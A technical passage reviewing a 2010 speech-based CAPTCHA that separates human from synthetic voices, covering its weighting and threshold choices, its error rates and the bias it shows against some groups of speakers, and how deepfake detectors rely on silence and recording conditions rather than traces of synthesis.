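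In a separate user study, about 100 people, mostly college students aged 20 to 25, received some guidance and then took the test once. About 97% of them passed. Two of 50 new sentences from the Microsoft synthesiser (4%) also passed. With so few clips, the true pass rate for the synthesiser could plausibly be between about 0.5% and 14%.

The average time to complete the test was 7.8 seconds, according to Gao and colleagues. Their breakdown of the times points to a higher figure:

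| Time | Share of users |
|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | 20% |
| 6 to 10 seconds | 48% |
| 10 to 14 seconds | 21% |
| 14 to 18 seconds | 11% |

Using the midpoint of each time band, and 5 seconds for the fastest group, gives an average of about 9 seconds. The average could be 7.8 seconds only if nearly everyone finished at the very bottom of their band. Both times are short for a CAPTCHA, and 68% of participants said they preferred this one to a text-based one.

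### Results with other synthesisers

Gao and colleagues also tried the detector, with the same weights and threshold, on two other speech programs. It passed 48% of TextAloud clips and 39% of DSpeech clips as human, compared with 4% for the Microsoft synthesiser. The paper reports these results in its conclusions without giving the number of clips.

For a website, the pass rate of the attacker's best synthesiser matters most, because the attacker chooses which one to use. A bot can also try again. If its attempts are independent, a bot using TextAloud passes within three tries 86% of the time, compared with 12% for the Microsoft synthesiser.

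The names TextAloud and DSpeech do not identify a method of synthesis, because both programs can use other companies' voices. TMCnet (2009) reported on new Nuance voices that worked with TextAloud. According to a product listing by GPII, an accessibility initiative, DSpeech works with any voice engine that follows version 4 or 5 of SAPI, Microsoft's standard interface for speech software. The Speech SDK uses the same interface, so DSpeech could have played a Microsoft voice. Because Gao and colleagues do not name the voices, readers cannot tell whether the detector failed on a different kind of synthesis or on something simpler, such as a different volume setting.

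The 2010 paper suggests that changing the weights or the threshold could lower these pass rates "to some extent", and leaves a general method for different synthesisers to future work. It does not report new settings or how many people they would reject. Retuning also requires clips from the attacker's synthesiser, which a website does not normally have in advance.

Shirali-Shahreza and colleagues in Toronto tested their detector on synthesisers that were missing from its training data. They took 18 systems from the 2009 Blizzard Challenge, a contest in which research groups build synthetic voices from the same human recordings, and divided them into three groups of six. They trained on two groups and tested on the third, and repeated this for each group. The detector examined the spectrum around each point where one speech sound meets the next, rather than energy and zero crossings, because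 these joins are a known weakness of concatenative synthesis. It was right about 80% of the time, both for these systems and for a large collection of human speech. That detection rate is higher than 52% or 61%, but the detector also rejected about one human recording in five.

The researchers' large collection of human speech contained background noise, while the synthetic clips had almost none. A classifier trained on both could have learned to separate noisy recordings from clean ones. To avoid this, they trained it only on the contest data, which included the original human voice that the synthesisers had imitated.

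Gao and colleagues did not simulate an attacker who adapts, for example by turning down the volume of the synthetic voice. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in *Attacking and Defending Behind a Psychoacoustics-Based CAPTCHA*, which cites the 2010 scheme as an example of a CAPTCHA based on people's ability to produce speech. Their own CAPTCHA requires the visitor to react to a short sound hidden in music. An attacker who chose the best threshold for a simple matching program succeeded 29% of the time, even with the defences in place. Making the hidden sound 10 decibels quieter reduced this to 8.2%.

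### Why a weight of 0.98 does not make amplitude the most important feature

On its own, amplitude hardly separates human from synthetic speech, even though its final weight is 98 times that of energy or the zero-crossing rate. At a threshold that rejects 3% of the human recordings, amplitude alone would detect between 15% and 27% of the synthetic ones.

Multiplying both sides of the final rule by 100 shows how the other two features can still matter. A recording counts as synthetic if

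*E* + 98*M* + *Z* > 1

Suppose that normalisation puts every feature between 0 and 1. A recording then exceeds the threshold on amplitude alone if *M* is above 1/98, or about 0.01. The detector rejected at most 3% of the human recordings, so at most 3% of them can have had such a value. Amplitude alone can therefore explain the detection of at most 27% of the synthetic clips. At least another 70% exceeded the threshold only with the help of energy and the zero-crossing rate, which each have a weight of 0.01.

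Two invented recordings with the same amplitude show the effect:

| | *E* | *M* | *Z* | *E* + 98*M* + *Z* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | 0.10 | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.45 | Human |
| Recording B | 0.60 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 1.30 | Synthetic |

Amplitude has a weight of 0.98 but adds the same amount, 0.196, to both sums. The difference comes entirely from the other two features.

In a weighted sum, a feature's influence on the differences between scores depends on its weight multiplied by its spread. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, illustrates this with a model that predicts the wages of 534 people. Age has more influence in this model than union membership, although its weight is only about a quarter as large (−0.031 per year, compared with −0.117 for not belonging to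 a union). Age has a standard deviation of about 12 years, while the union variable is either 0 or 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.4. Multiplying the size of each weight by the variable's standard deviation gives about 0.36 for age and 0.05 for union membership.

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, describe the same mistake in university league tables and other indices, whose weights readers take as a measure of importance. In their example, a dean rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, each weighted one third. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two and the three are unrelated, publications explain 78% of the variation in the final rating, and teaching and administration about 1.6% each.

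Even when features have equal spreads, positively correlated features have more influence on the combined score than their weights suggest. In a second version of the example, all three scores have the same variance, but teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7. Each of them then shares 66% of its variation with the final rating, while publications share only 23%. *Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) shows how to remove this effect using the inverse of the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between all pairs of features.

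Energy and average amplitude carry nearly the same information, so if all three features had the same spread and equal weights, the strength of the signal would count roughly twice. Correlation also makes individual weights hard to interpret. In scikit-learn's wage model, age and work experience are so closely related that their weights change considerably, and sometimes swap signs, when the model is fitted to different parts of the data. The CAPTCHA's weights are not tightly determined either. The row with an energy weight of 0.22 gives 5% false rejections and 95% detection, almost as good as the chosen row, where the energy weight is only 0.01.

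### The missing normalisation

Interpreting the weights requires knowing how Gao and colleagues normalised the values, which they do not specify. Min-max normalisation subtracts the smallest value in the data and divides by the difference between the largest and smallest, so every value lies between 0 and 1. Standardisation subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, so every feature has the same spread.

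The results do not fit the assumption that the features were standardised. If all three had a standard deviation of 1, amplitude would have 98 times as much influence on the score as either of the others, and the detector would perform about as badly as a detector using amplitude alone.

Min-max normalisation is also hard to reconcile with them. About 12% of the human recordings had an amplitude above 7 million, but the detector rejected only 3% of all human recordings. At least 9% therefore had an amplitude above 7 million and a normalised value below 1/98, which is possible only if the largest amplitude in the data was about 680 million or more. That is at least 47 times the highest human value, so it would have to come from a synthetic clip. Because energy grows with the square of amplitude, that clip's energy would be so large that almost every other clip would have a normalised energy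 close to 0. Most synthetic clips would then have to exceed the threshold mainly through the zero-crossing rate, which makes a detection rate of 97% unlikely.

Gao and colleagues may instead have divided each feature by its own constant. The choice of constant can make a weight arbitrarily large or small. For example, dividing amplitude by a number ten times as large and multiplying its weight by ten leaves every decision the same.

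A working website also needs fixed constants, because it must judge each new recording on its own. Paruolo and colleagues point out that standardised scores from different years are not comparable if the mean and variance have changed. Similarly, if the CAPTCHA took its minimum and maximum from that day's recordings, one very loud recording could change all the other scores. The paper gives no constants, so nobody can apply the published weights to a new recording.

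### Numbers that cannot be right

The printed zero-crossing values are too large to be counts under either of the paper's two definitions. The paper first describes the feature in words as the number of samples per second above zero, but its formula counts sign changes. The two differ because a fast wave changes sign more often than a slow one, while both spend about half their time above zero.

The window is 50 samples long and is described as half a frame, which implies an unusually low sampling rate of 5 kHz. *WAVEFORMATEX structure (mmreg.h)*, Microsoft's reference page for a Windows audio format, lists 8, 11.025, 22.05 and 44.1 kHz as common rates. Even at 8 kHz, half a frame would have 80 samples.

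The paper's energy values are too large for 50-sample frames. With 16-bit samples, the energy of one frame is at most about 5.4 × 10¹⁰. Reaching the paper's lowest energy threshold, 4.6 × 10¹⁴, would take about 8,600 frames at maximum volume, or 86 seconds of sound at one frame every 10 milliseconds. Nobody in the user study needed more than 18 seconds, yet 19% of the human recordings exceeded the threshold.

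The percentages may still be valid despite these errors. If a fault in the program multiplied every energy value by the same factor, the recordings would keep their order, and a threshold multiplied by that factor would separate them just as well. But the printed thresholds would be useless to anyone rebuilding the detector, who would have to collect new recordings and choose the settings again.

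## Choosing a threshold: rejected people against undetected synthesisers

The 2010 CAPTCHA classifies a recording as synthetic if its weighted score exceeds 0.01. A different threshold would change how many people the test rejects and how many synthetic voices it lets through.

### How one threshold sets both errors

A detector applies the same threshold to human and synthetic recordings, so raising it lowers both the false rejection rate and the detection rate, or leaves them unchanged. If the two groups of scores overlap, detecting every synthetic recording means rejecting some people. King (2026) concludes in *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* that any threshold used in practice will label some genuine speech as fake.

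A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the compromise at each threshold as a point, with the false rejection rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis. A very high threshold rejects nothing and lies in the bottom left corner, while a very low one rejects everything and lies in the top right. A good detector's curve rises along the left edge and passes close to the top left corner. Guessing gives the diagonal from bottom left to top right, where the detector rejects people and bots equally often. The equal error rate (EER) is the false rejection rate at the point where the curve crosses the other diagonal.

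A detection error trade-off (DET) curve plots the pass rate instead of the detection rate. Better detectors have curves closer to the bottom left, and the EER is the value at which the two coordinates are equal. Ahmad, Ahmed and Imtiaz (2026), in *Classical Machine Learning Baselines for Deepfake Audio Detection on the Fake-or-Real Dataset*, report EERs of 7.3% and 6.6% for their best detector. They add that both errors could be kept at around 5% at once. Their own curves rule this out, because moving away from the EER point cannot lower both errors.

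### Each feature on its own

Gao and colleagues tested each feature separately at several thresholds, on the same recordings they later used to choose the weights. The printed threshold values are implausibly large, but the percentages are still usable. The pass rates below are 100% minus the detection rates in the paper.

For short-time energy, the results were:

| Threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Pass rate |
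|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 × 10¹⁴ | 19% | 100% | 0% |
| 5.5 × 10¹⁴ | 15% | 90% | 10% |
| 6.0 × 10¹⁴ | 6% | 86% | 14% |
| 7.0 × 10¹⁴ | 4% | 80% | 20% |
| 8.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3% | 79% | 21% |
| 9.0 × 10¹⁴ | 3% | 75% | 25% |
| 1.02 × 10¹⁵ | 0% | 65% | 35% |

For the zero-crossing rate:

| Threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 × 10²² | 11% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.0 × 10²³ | 10% | 95% | 5% |
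| 2.0 × 10²³ | 5% | 80% | 20% |
| 2.64 × 10²³ | 1% | 66% | 34% |
| 5.62 × 10²³ | 0% | 43% | 57% |

For average amplitude:

| Threshold | False rejection rate | Detection rate | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79,903 | 94% | 100% | 0% |
| 1,000,000 | 73% | 69% | 31% |
| 1,400,000 | 54% | 51% | 49% |
| 2,008,000 | 42% | 45% | 55% |
| 4,000,000 | 19% | 32% | 68% |
| 7,049,500 | 12% | 27% | 73% |
| 14,445,326 | 0% | 15% | 85% |

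Each row is a point on that feature's ROC curve. According to the zero-crossing table, a website that tolerates 5% false rejections would catch 80% of the synthetic clips, and one that tolerates 10% would catch 95%.

Gao and colleagues do not report EERs, but interpolating between the rows gives estimates. For energy, the two error rates cross between the second and third rows, where the false rejection rate falls from 15% to 6% and the pass rate rises from 10% to 14%. If both change evenly, they meet 5/13 of the way along, at about 11.5%. If they change unevenly, the EER could be anywhere from 10% to 14%. The same method gives the other two values.

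| Feature | EER, interpolated (not in the paper) | Range the rows allow |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-crossing rate | about 9% | 5–10% |
| Energy | about 11.5% | 10–14% |
| Average amplitude | about 51% | 49–54% |

Amplitude has an EER of 51%, so it does no better than guessing at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. Its curve is slightly below the diagonal at low thresholds but above it at high ones, because 15% of the synthetic clips had a larger amplitude than any human recording. A threshold set at the highest human amplitude would catch those clips without rejecting any human recordings, but it would miss the other 85%.

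The gap between energy and amplitude is strange because the two normally carry almost the same information. If the program summed the frame energies but averaged the frame amplitudes, energy also depended on the length of the recording.

### Why no feature met the target alone

No threshold in the energy table meets the target of under 10% false rejections and over 90% detection. Detection exceeds 90% only at 19% false rejections, and when false rejections drop below 10%, detection is down to 86%. Amplitude falls far short of the target.

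The zero-crossing rate missed the target by one recording. At the second threshold it detected 95% of the clips but rejected 10 of 100 human recordings, and the target required fewer than 10. A threshold of about 1.2 × 10²³, between two rows of the table, would probably have met the target, with roughly 9% false rejections and 92% detection, so the failure depends partly on which thresholds the table lists. Ten rejections in 100 are also compatible with a true rate of 5.5% to 17% (95% interval, Wilson method), which is too wide a range to show whether the feature meets the target or just misses it.

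On the same recordings, the weighted score had 3% false rejections and 3% undetected synthetic speech. Its EER was therefore 3%, about a third of the zero-crossing rate's, although the weights were picked from a large number of combinations.

### How many of the rejected visitors are bots

The probability that a rejected visitor is a bot depends on the two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of all attempts that come from bots. Suppose 1% of attempts come from bots, and the detector rejects 3% of people and 97% of bots. Among 10,000 attempts, it rejects 97 of the 100 bots and 297 of the 9,900 people, so only about a quarter of the 394 rejected visitors are bots.

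| Share of attempts from bots | Bots rejected per 10,000 attempts | People rejected per 10,000 attempts | Bots among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,850 | 150 | 97% |
| 10% | 970 | 270 | 78% |
| 1% | 97 | 297 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 300 | 3% |

The test still works as a filter. In the 1% case, it admits 9,603 people and 3 bots, so bots fall from 1% of all visitors to 0.03% of those admitted. But a rejection is weak evidence that a particular visitor is a bot, and a site that banned everyone who failed would mostly ban people.

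A higher threshold makes a rejection more reliable but lets more bots in. The zero-crossing threshold that rejects 1% of people detects 66% of bots, so about a third get in. At the same base rate, 40% of the visitors it rejects would be bots.

Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, work through the same problem for deepfake fraud. Their hypothetical defence stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of legitimate conversations. If 1% of conversations are attacks, 47.6% of its interventions are justified. That share falls to 8.3% if 0.1% are attacks, and to 0.9% if 0.01% are, although the ROC curve is the same in all three cases. They note that the acceptable share depends on how disruptive an intervention is, since a callback before a large transfer is less of a nuisance than a blocked routine call.

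Test datasets give a misleading impression of how common fakes are. In *SoK*, a survey of deepfake datasets, Layton, Tucker and colleagues found that fakes make up 88% of a typical speech dataset, although nobody has measured their share of real traffic. When they applied a detector widely regarded as the best to a call-centre scenario, only one in 333 flagged calls was fake. Gao and colleagues tested their chosen settings on 600 new recordings, 100 of them synthetic, which is similar to the share a website would see under heavy attack.

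### Repeated attempts and small samples

A bot that fails can request another sentence. If each attempt passes with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With the Microsoft synthesiser's 4% pass rate, a bot gets through within ten tries about 33% of the time. With the 48% pass rate that the paper reports for TextAloud, it gets through within two tries 73% of the time. On average, a bot needs 25 attempts per success with the Microsoft synthesiser and about two with TextAloud.

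Limiting attempts helps, but a low pass rate matters more. To keep a bot's chance of passing within ten tries below 5%, the detector could let through only about 0.5% of synthetic clips. In the single-feature tables, only the thresholds that caught every synthetic clip had a pass rate that low. Those thresholds rejected 11% of people when the feature was the zero-crossing rate and 19% when it was energy.

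A detector that catches all 100 synthetic clips in a test may still miss some in use. If the true pass rate for synthetic clips were 3%, the detector would still catch all 100 about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that the pass rate is below 1% takes about 300 synthetic clips without a miss.

In its final test, the CAPTCHA detected 96 of 100 new Microsoft clips. By the Wilson method, the true detection rate lies between about 90% and 98%, so a bot would pass about 2% to 10% of the time. Over ten tries, its chance of passing at least once is roughly 15% to 65%.

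These calculations assume that attempts are independent, so their results may be too high or too low. A synthetic voice at a given volume may pass or fail fairly consistently, and an attacker who finds a setting that works can keep using it.

The human results have a similar problem. The detector rejected 20 (4%) of 500 recordings, ten from each of 50 students, but the paper does not report rejections per person. If the rejections were spread evenly, almost everybody would pass on a second try. If two students failed all ten times, the sample would effectively be 50 people rather than 500 recordings, and the test could shut out anywhere from about 1% to 13% of people.

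### Who is rejected by mistake

The 2010 study offers little evidence on this, because most of its participants were students. Gao and colleagues report no results for children, older people or people with speech impairments.

Because a score above the threshold means "bot", the formula should reject quiet speakers less often. People who speak loudly or very close to the microphone get higher energy and amplitude values, and a hissing microphone or a noisy room raises the zero-crossing rate. If the program added up its frame values, slow readers and people who repeat syllables would also score higher because their recordings last longer. Nobody has tested these predictions on the CAPTCHA.

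Better evidence exists for later detectors, which use other features. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors on about 0.9 million human recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. They fixed the thresholds beforehand on the 2019 ASVspoof data, as an operator would have to. Most of the detectors rejected men more often than women, and teenagers and people in their sixties more often than other age groups. Speakers with South Asian and Australian accents were also generally rejected more often. One detector, at the threshold that balanced its errors on the ASVspoof data, rejected women with a South Asian accent 52 percentage points more often than women of the same age with a Canadian accent. The same detector rejected Australian women 40 points more often than Canadian women, but among men it rejected Australians least often.

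Stuttering had the largest effect. At the preset thresholds, the six detectors rejected on average between 71% and 87% of the recordings of people who stutter. Their average EER rose from 5.3% on the original ASVspoof data to 36.3% when these recordings replaced the fluent speech. Some of this effect may not be due to stuttering, because the stuttered speech came from podcasts and the fluent speech from a different dataset.

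*SCDF* (2025), which introduces a dataset for measuring such bias, also found lower error rates for women, but no statistically significant difference between languages in how detectors scored human speech. *Gender Fairness in Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) criticises the field's reliance on the EER, because an overall figure does not show how errors are distributed among groups.

Whether a detector accepts a real person can depend as much on the recording channel as on the speaker. Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025), in *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, investigated why their detectors did badly on the test data of ASVspoof 5, a later edition of the challenge. One detector recognised nearly all the fakes, and its errors came from human recordings that had been compressed, sometimes extremely. *What Counts as Real?* (2026) reports that detectors also frequently mistake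 harmless processing of human speech for spoofing. A person on a poor connection, or one whose software cleans up the sound, may therefore be more likely to be rejected than a person in a quiet studio.

### When the synthesiser changes

The false rejection rate depends only on the people and their recordings, so it should stay about the same when a new synthesiser appears, whereas the pass rate depends only on the synthesiser. In the 2010 tests, new speakers barely changed the false rejection rate, but TextAloud clips passed twelve times as often as clips from the Microsoft synthesiser, a difference nobody could have predicted by testing the Microsoft clips alone.

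The operator can respond by lowering the threshold, and a simple model gives an idea of how many people this would reject. Suppose the human and synthetic scores follow bell curves of equal width. The reported rates then fix the distance between the curves, which is 3.8 standard deviations for the Microsoft synthesiser but only 1.9 for TextAloud and 2.2 for DSpeech. The model gives these false rejection rates:

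| Synthesiser | Detection rate at 3% false rejections | False rejections needed to detect 90% | False rejections needed to detect 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 97% | 0.7% | 3% |
| DSpeech | 61% | 19% | 39% |
| TextAloud | 52% | 26% | 48% |

Real scores are unlikely to follow such neat curves, so the figures are only illustrative. Whatever the shape of the scores, lowering the threshold moves the detector along its ROC curve towards more rejected people. The website does not know which software a bot uses, so it has to apply the threshold set for the most human-like synthesiser to everyone. If 1% of attempts come from bots and the detector rejects 26% of people to catch 90% of bots, only about 3% of rejected visitors are bots. New weights could produce a better curve, but they would have to work against all the synthesisers at once.

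*LAION-Mobile* (2026) reports a comparable result for detectors of AI-generated photos. With thresholds set on images from 2019-era generators, several detectors each flagged at most 11% of real smartphone photos. When the thresholds were refitted to modern images by the same rule, these detectors each flagged between 17% and 91% of them.

Rescaling the finished score does not improve the trade-off between rejected people and undetected synthesisers. Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure* that any transformation that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the ROC curve and the EER unchanged. Every threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new one that rejects exactly the same recordings, so rescaling can only move the detector to another point on the same curve.

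A fixed threshold can also fail when the human recordings change. Zhou and Wang applied a neural detector with an EER of 0.21% on ASVspoof data to speech collected from the internet, leaving its threshold unchanged. It rejected 78.7% of the genuine recordings and accepted only 0.3% of the fakes. The EER on the new data was 11.2%, but that figure assumes a threshold chosen using the correct labels.

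They then tried to adjust the threshold without labelled data by treating the top quarter of the new scores as human and the bottom quarter as fake. On the internet speech, this reduced the false rejection rate to 47.3%, with a pass rate of 1.5%. On a second dataset, where 96% of the recordings were fake, both quarters were mostly fake, and the adjusted detector accepted every fake.

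## Loudness, silence and recording conditions as the source of the differences

Energy, average amplitude and zero-crossing rate depend on the size or order of the samples. Synthesis can change these, but so can a closer microphone, a noisier room or a longer pause before the first word. Human and synthetic test recordings often differ in these conditions, so a detector can separate the two groups without picking up any trace of synthesis.

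### How a file's preparation changes the three features

Human speech is recorded in a room with a microphone, and both add noise to every pause. The recording usually starts a little before the first word and ends a little after the last. Speech synthesis software writes its samples directly to a file. It may scale every file to the same peak level, and its pauses may be short, missing or made of exact zeros (digital silence).

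The table below shows the effect for one voice reading one sentence. The energy and amplitude values are invented. In the speech, the average squared sample is 100, the average absolute sample is 8, and the sign changes 24 times per 100 samples. The sign-change count follows from Atal and Rabiner's averages if 70% of the speech is voiced and 30% unvoiced. The count for a quiet room is their average for silence. The room's noise is too faint to affect energy or amplitude.

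| Content of the pauses | Energy per sample | Amplitude per sample | Crossings per 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital silence, 10% of the file | 90 | 7.2 | 21.6 |
| Digital silence, 40% of the file | 60 | 4.8 | 14.4 |
| Quiet-room noise, 40% of the file | 60 | 4.8 | 24.7 |
| Faint white noise, 40% of the file | 60 | 4.8 | 34.4 |
| Quiet-room noise, 40% of the file, volume doubled | 240 | 9.6 | 24.7 |

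The voice is the same in every row, but energy varies by a factor of four and the zero-crossing rate by a factor of 2.4. Digital silence has no zero crossings because all its samples have the same value.

Energy and amplitude, which ignore the order of the samples, follow directly from the distribution of sample values. Let *p*(*k*) be the share of samples in a recording that have the value *k*. Then

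energy per sample = Σ *p*(*k*) *k*²

amplitude per sample = Σ *p*(*k*) |*k*|

Two recordings with the same distribution therefore have the same energy and amplitude per sample, though not necessarily the same zero-crossing rate.

### Traces of synthesis and traces of the file

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, drew a causal diagram of how a recording in a detection dataset comes about. It starts with the mechanism that produced the speech, either a human vocal tract or a synthesis system. Arrows lead from there to the waveform and to the correct label. The diagram distinguishes three kinds of trace in the waveform:

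| Trace | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic artefact | Phase errors from a vocoder | The method of synthesis |
| Idiosyncratic artefact | Unnatural pauses, scaling to a fixed peak | The way a particular system prepares its files |
| Channel effect | Telephone or internet compression | Transmission, whoever or whatever is speaking |

Loudness and pauses separate human from synthetic speech mainly when a dataset's synthetic files happen to be prepared differently from its human recordings. A new synthesiser with other settings can reverse the difference.

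Rubio and colleagues call such a trace a shortcut only if it correlates with the label in the training data and the detector has encoded it. The second condition distinguishes shortcuts from general difficulty with new recordings. Poor telephone lines make nearly every detector worse, whereas a change in the pauses harms only detectors that rely on them.

Editing the pauses in a finished recording does not change the traces a vocoder left in the speech, so if the edit makes a detector fail, the detector was relying on the pauses. King warns that flaws in a dataset "can and *will* be exploited by machine learning".

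### Differences in sample values

In *Effects of Waveform PMF on Anti-Spoofing Detection*, Lapidot and Bonastre (2019) counted how often each possible sample value occurs in genuine recordings and in synthesised, converted and replayed ones. The resulting lists of shares *p*(*k*), called probability mass functions (PMFs), differed significantly between the two groups.

*Genuinization of Speech waveform PMF for speaker detection spoofing and countermeasures* (Lapidot and Bonastre, 2023) used a simple energy threshold to remove the non-speech parts from the logical-access training data of ASVspoof 2019, which contains synthetic and converted speech. The distributions of sample values for genuine and spoofed speech then looked very similar. Since energy and amplitude per sample follow from these distributions, most of the overall difference in these two features must have come from the pauses.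 The comparison uses plots of all recordings pooled together, so individual recordings may still differ, and it does not cover the zero-crossing rate.

In *ASVspoof2019 vs. ASVspoof5*, Weizman, Ben-Shimol and Lapidot (2025) measure such differences, partly with a modified Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. This distance is based on the gap between two cumulative distributions and is 0 if they are identical.

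| Part of the dataset | Human vs synthetic, ASVspoof 2019 | Human vs synthetic, ASVspoof 5 | Human, 2019 training data vs human, ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Development | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Test | 0.48 | 0.06 | 0.54 |

The largest distances are between the human recordings in the 2019 data, which were made in a semi-anechoic room, and those in ASVspoof 5, which come from a different speech collection. Within the 2019 data, the human recordings of the three parts are only 0.08 apart. Two other distance measures show the same pattern. A threshold on these values would therefore depend more on which human recordings were used to set it than on the effects of speech synthesis.

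These differences can make a trained detector reject most human recordings from another dataset. Weizman and colleagues trained a neural detector on the 2019 data and fixed its threshold on the 2019 development set. It wrongly rejected 0.19% of the human recordings in the 2019 test set, but 60% in the ASVspoof 5 development set and 89% in its test set. Part of the 89% is due to compression, because the organisers passed the ASVspoof 5 test recordings through codecs.

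Recording equipment has a measurable effect even in datasets without any synthetic speech. Lapidot, Delgado and colleagues, in *Speech database and protocol validation using waveform entropy*, calculated the entropy of each recording's sample values:

*H* = −Σ *p*(*k*) log₂ *p*(*k*)

Entropy measures how widely the samples spread over the possible values. Recording the same speech at twice the volume raises the entropy by about one bit. In TIMIT, a collection recorded in a single booth with the same type of microphone, the training and test parts had nearly identical entropies. In RSR 2015, speakers used six handsets, three mostly in the development part and three mostly in the test part, and the entropies of one part were shifted relative to the other. The researchers had removed the pauses from both collections, so the shift was in the speech itself. They also found unexpected differences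 between the human recordings in the three parts of ASVspoof 2017, a dataset of replayed speech.

### How much silence alone reveals

The clearest evidence that detectors can rely on recording conditions instead of synthesis traces comes from detectors that receive almost no speech information. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that human recordings in ASVspoof 2019 had much longer silences at the start and end than many synthetic ones. Text-to-speech developers usually trim silence from the training recordings, because pauses of arbitrary length make training less certain, so the synthetic speech begins and ends abruptly.

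A small neural network trained on a single number per recording, the length of the silence before the speech, had an EER of 15.1% on the test set. Its EER on the development set was 31.1%, because fewer of the synthesisers there had a distinctive silence length. The network also did far better than chance on the two ASVspoof 2021 test sets, with EERs of 19.9% and 17.4%.

Full detectors appear to have used the same cue. When Müller and colleagues (2021) trimmed the silence, the EER of RawNet2, a network that works on the raw waveform and served as an official baseline in 2021, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Elabid and Arar (2026) point out in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* that Müller and colleagues do not state whether they also trimmed the test recordings. If they trimmed only the training recordings, the mismatch could explain part of the increase.

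Another experiment by Müller and colleagues avoids this ambiguity. They trained a recurrent network on unmodified recordings and tested it on the same test set with and without the silence at the ends. Removing the silence raised the EER from 7.4% to 35.3%. Giving the networks the length of the silence as an additional input did not improve them, presumably because they could already extract it from the audio.

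In *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) measured the share of silent frames in the whole recording, which averaged about 40% in human speech from ASVspoof 2019. Used as the only score, this share gave an EER of 18.2% on the test set. For the ten systems that start from text, the EER was between 0.2% and 7.9%. For the three that convert one person's recording into another person's voice, it was 46% to 47%, close to guessing, because converted speech keeps the pauses of the original.

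The share of silence in synthetic speech can vary between datasets even when the synthesis method is the same. In the 2019 test set, the share of silence identified a system combining Tacotron 2 with a neural vocoder almost perfectly, with an EER of 0.4%. In another dataset, speech from a Tacotron 2 system had about as much silence as human speech, so a detector that learned to use silence on the first dataset could not rely on it there.

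Removing the silence showed how little the detectors had learned about this first system's speech. AASIST, a neural detector that does well on the 2019 data, had an EER of 1.2% on this system when the recordings included silence. After Zhang and colleagues removed all silence and retrained the detector on the trimmed recordings, its EER was 45.6%. Some of the increase could be a side effect of cutting out pauses and joining the remaining pieces, which Zhang and colleagues suspect disturbed one of their other detectors.

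The silence at the two ends of a recording matters far more than the pauses between words. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), written by the organisers of that year's challenge, reports how a baseline detector performed when different silences were removed. It measures performance by a cost that combines the detector's errors with those of a speaker verification system, so lower is better.

| Non-speech removed | Cost |
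|---|---|
| None | 0.426 |
| Between words only | 0.471 |
| At the two ends only | 0.908 |
| All | 0.961 |

The challenge also included a hidden part with all non-speech removed, and researchers still use it. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) uses these hidden subsets for evaluation so that its models cannot benefit from pauses.

Larger pretrained models do not solve the problem by themselves. Elabid and Arar trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM Base, a network pretrained on 960 hours of speech. They used the 2019 data and left WavLM itself unchanged. When they trimmed only the ends of the test recordings, the EER rose at every layer, by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points.

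### Changing the recordings to find the shortcut

Rubio and colleagues first checked which of eleven properties separate human from synthetic speech in three editions of ASVspoof. The properties included the length of a recording's pauses and the power of its speech and non-speech parts. In the 2019 data, the properties related to pauses separated the two groups strongly in both training and testing. They separated them much less in the 2021 test data, mainly because the organisers had removed the pauses at the start of human recordings.

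The separation between genuine and spoofed speech nearly vanished in the ASVspoof 5 test data, where the organisers had trimmed the non-speech parts and normalised the energy. The differences remained in the training data, which they had not processed this way. Adding this training data to the 2019 data strengthened the shortcut, as pauses and some energy measures then separated the two groups even better.

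To find out whether detectors used these differences, Rubio and colleagues altered test recordings. Their detector combined a large self-supervised speech model, adapted to the task, with a neural classifier. They trained one version with RawBoost, which adds artificial noise and distortion, and another with a broader set of alterations, including trimmed pauses. They trained both only on the 2019 data. The table gives the detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error, on the 2019 test set after the same alteration was applied to human and synthetic recordings.

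| Alteration of all test recordings | Trained with RawBoost | Trained with trimmed pauses and other alterations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.203 |
| 4 seconds of digital silence at the start | 64 times as high | 11% lower |
| 4 seconds of white noise at the start | 66 times as high | 10% lower |
| Peak scaled to about 0.65 | 13% higher | 12% lower |
| Peak scaled to about 0.45 | 22% higher | 17% lower |
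| White noise added throughout, 5 dB below the speech | 6 times as high | 2.1 times as high |

The detector trained with RawBoost looked about 50 times better than the other version on the original test set. After silence was added, its detection cost was roughly 0.26, worse than the other version's 0.18. Rubio and colleagues acknowledge that removing the shortcut considerably worsened results on the original benchmark. Part of this loss comes from no longer having the shortcut, but the alterations made in training may also have hidden some real traces of synthesis.

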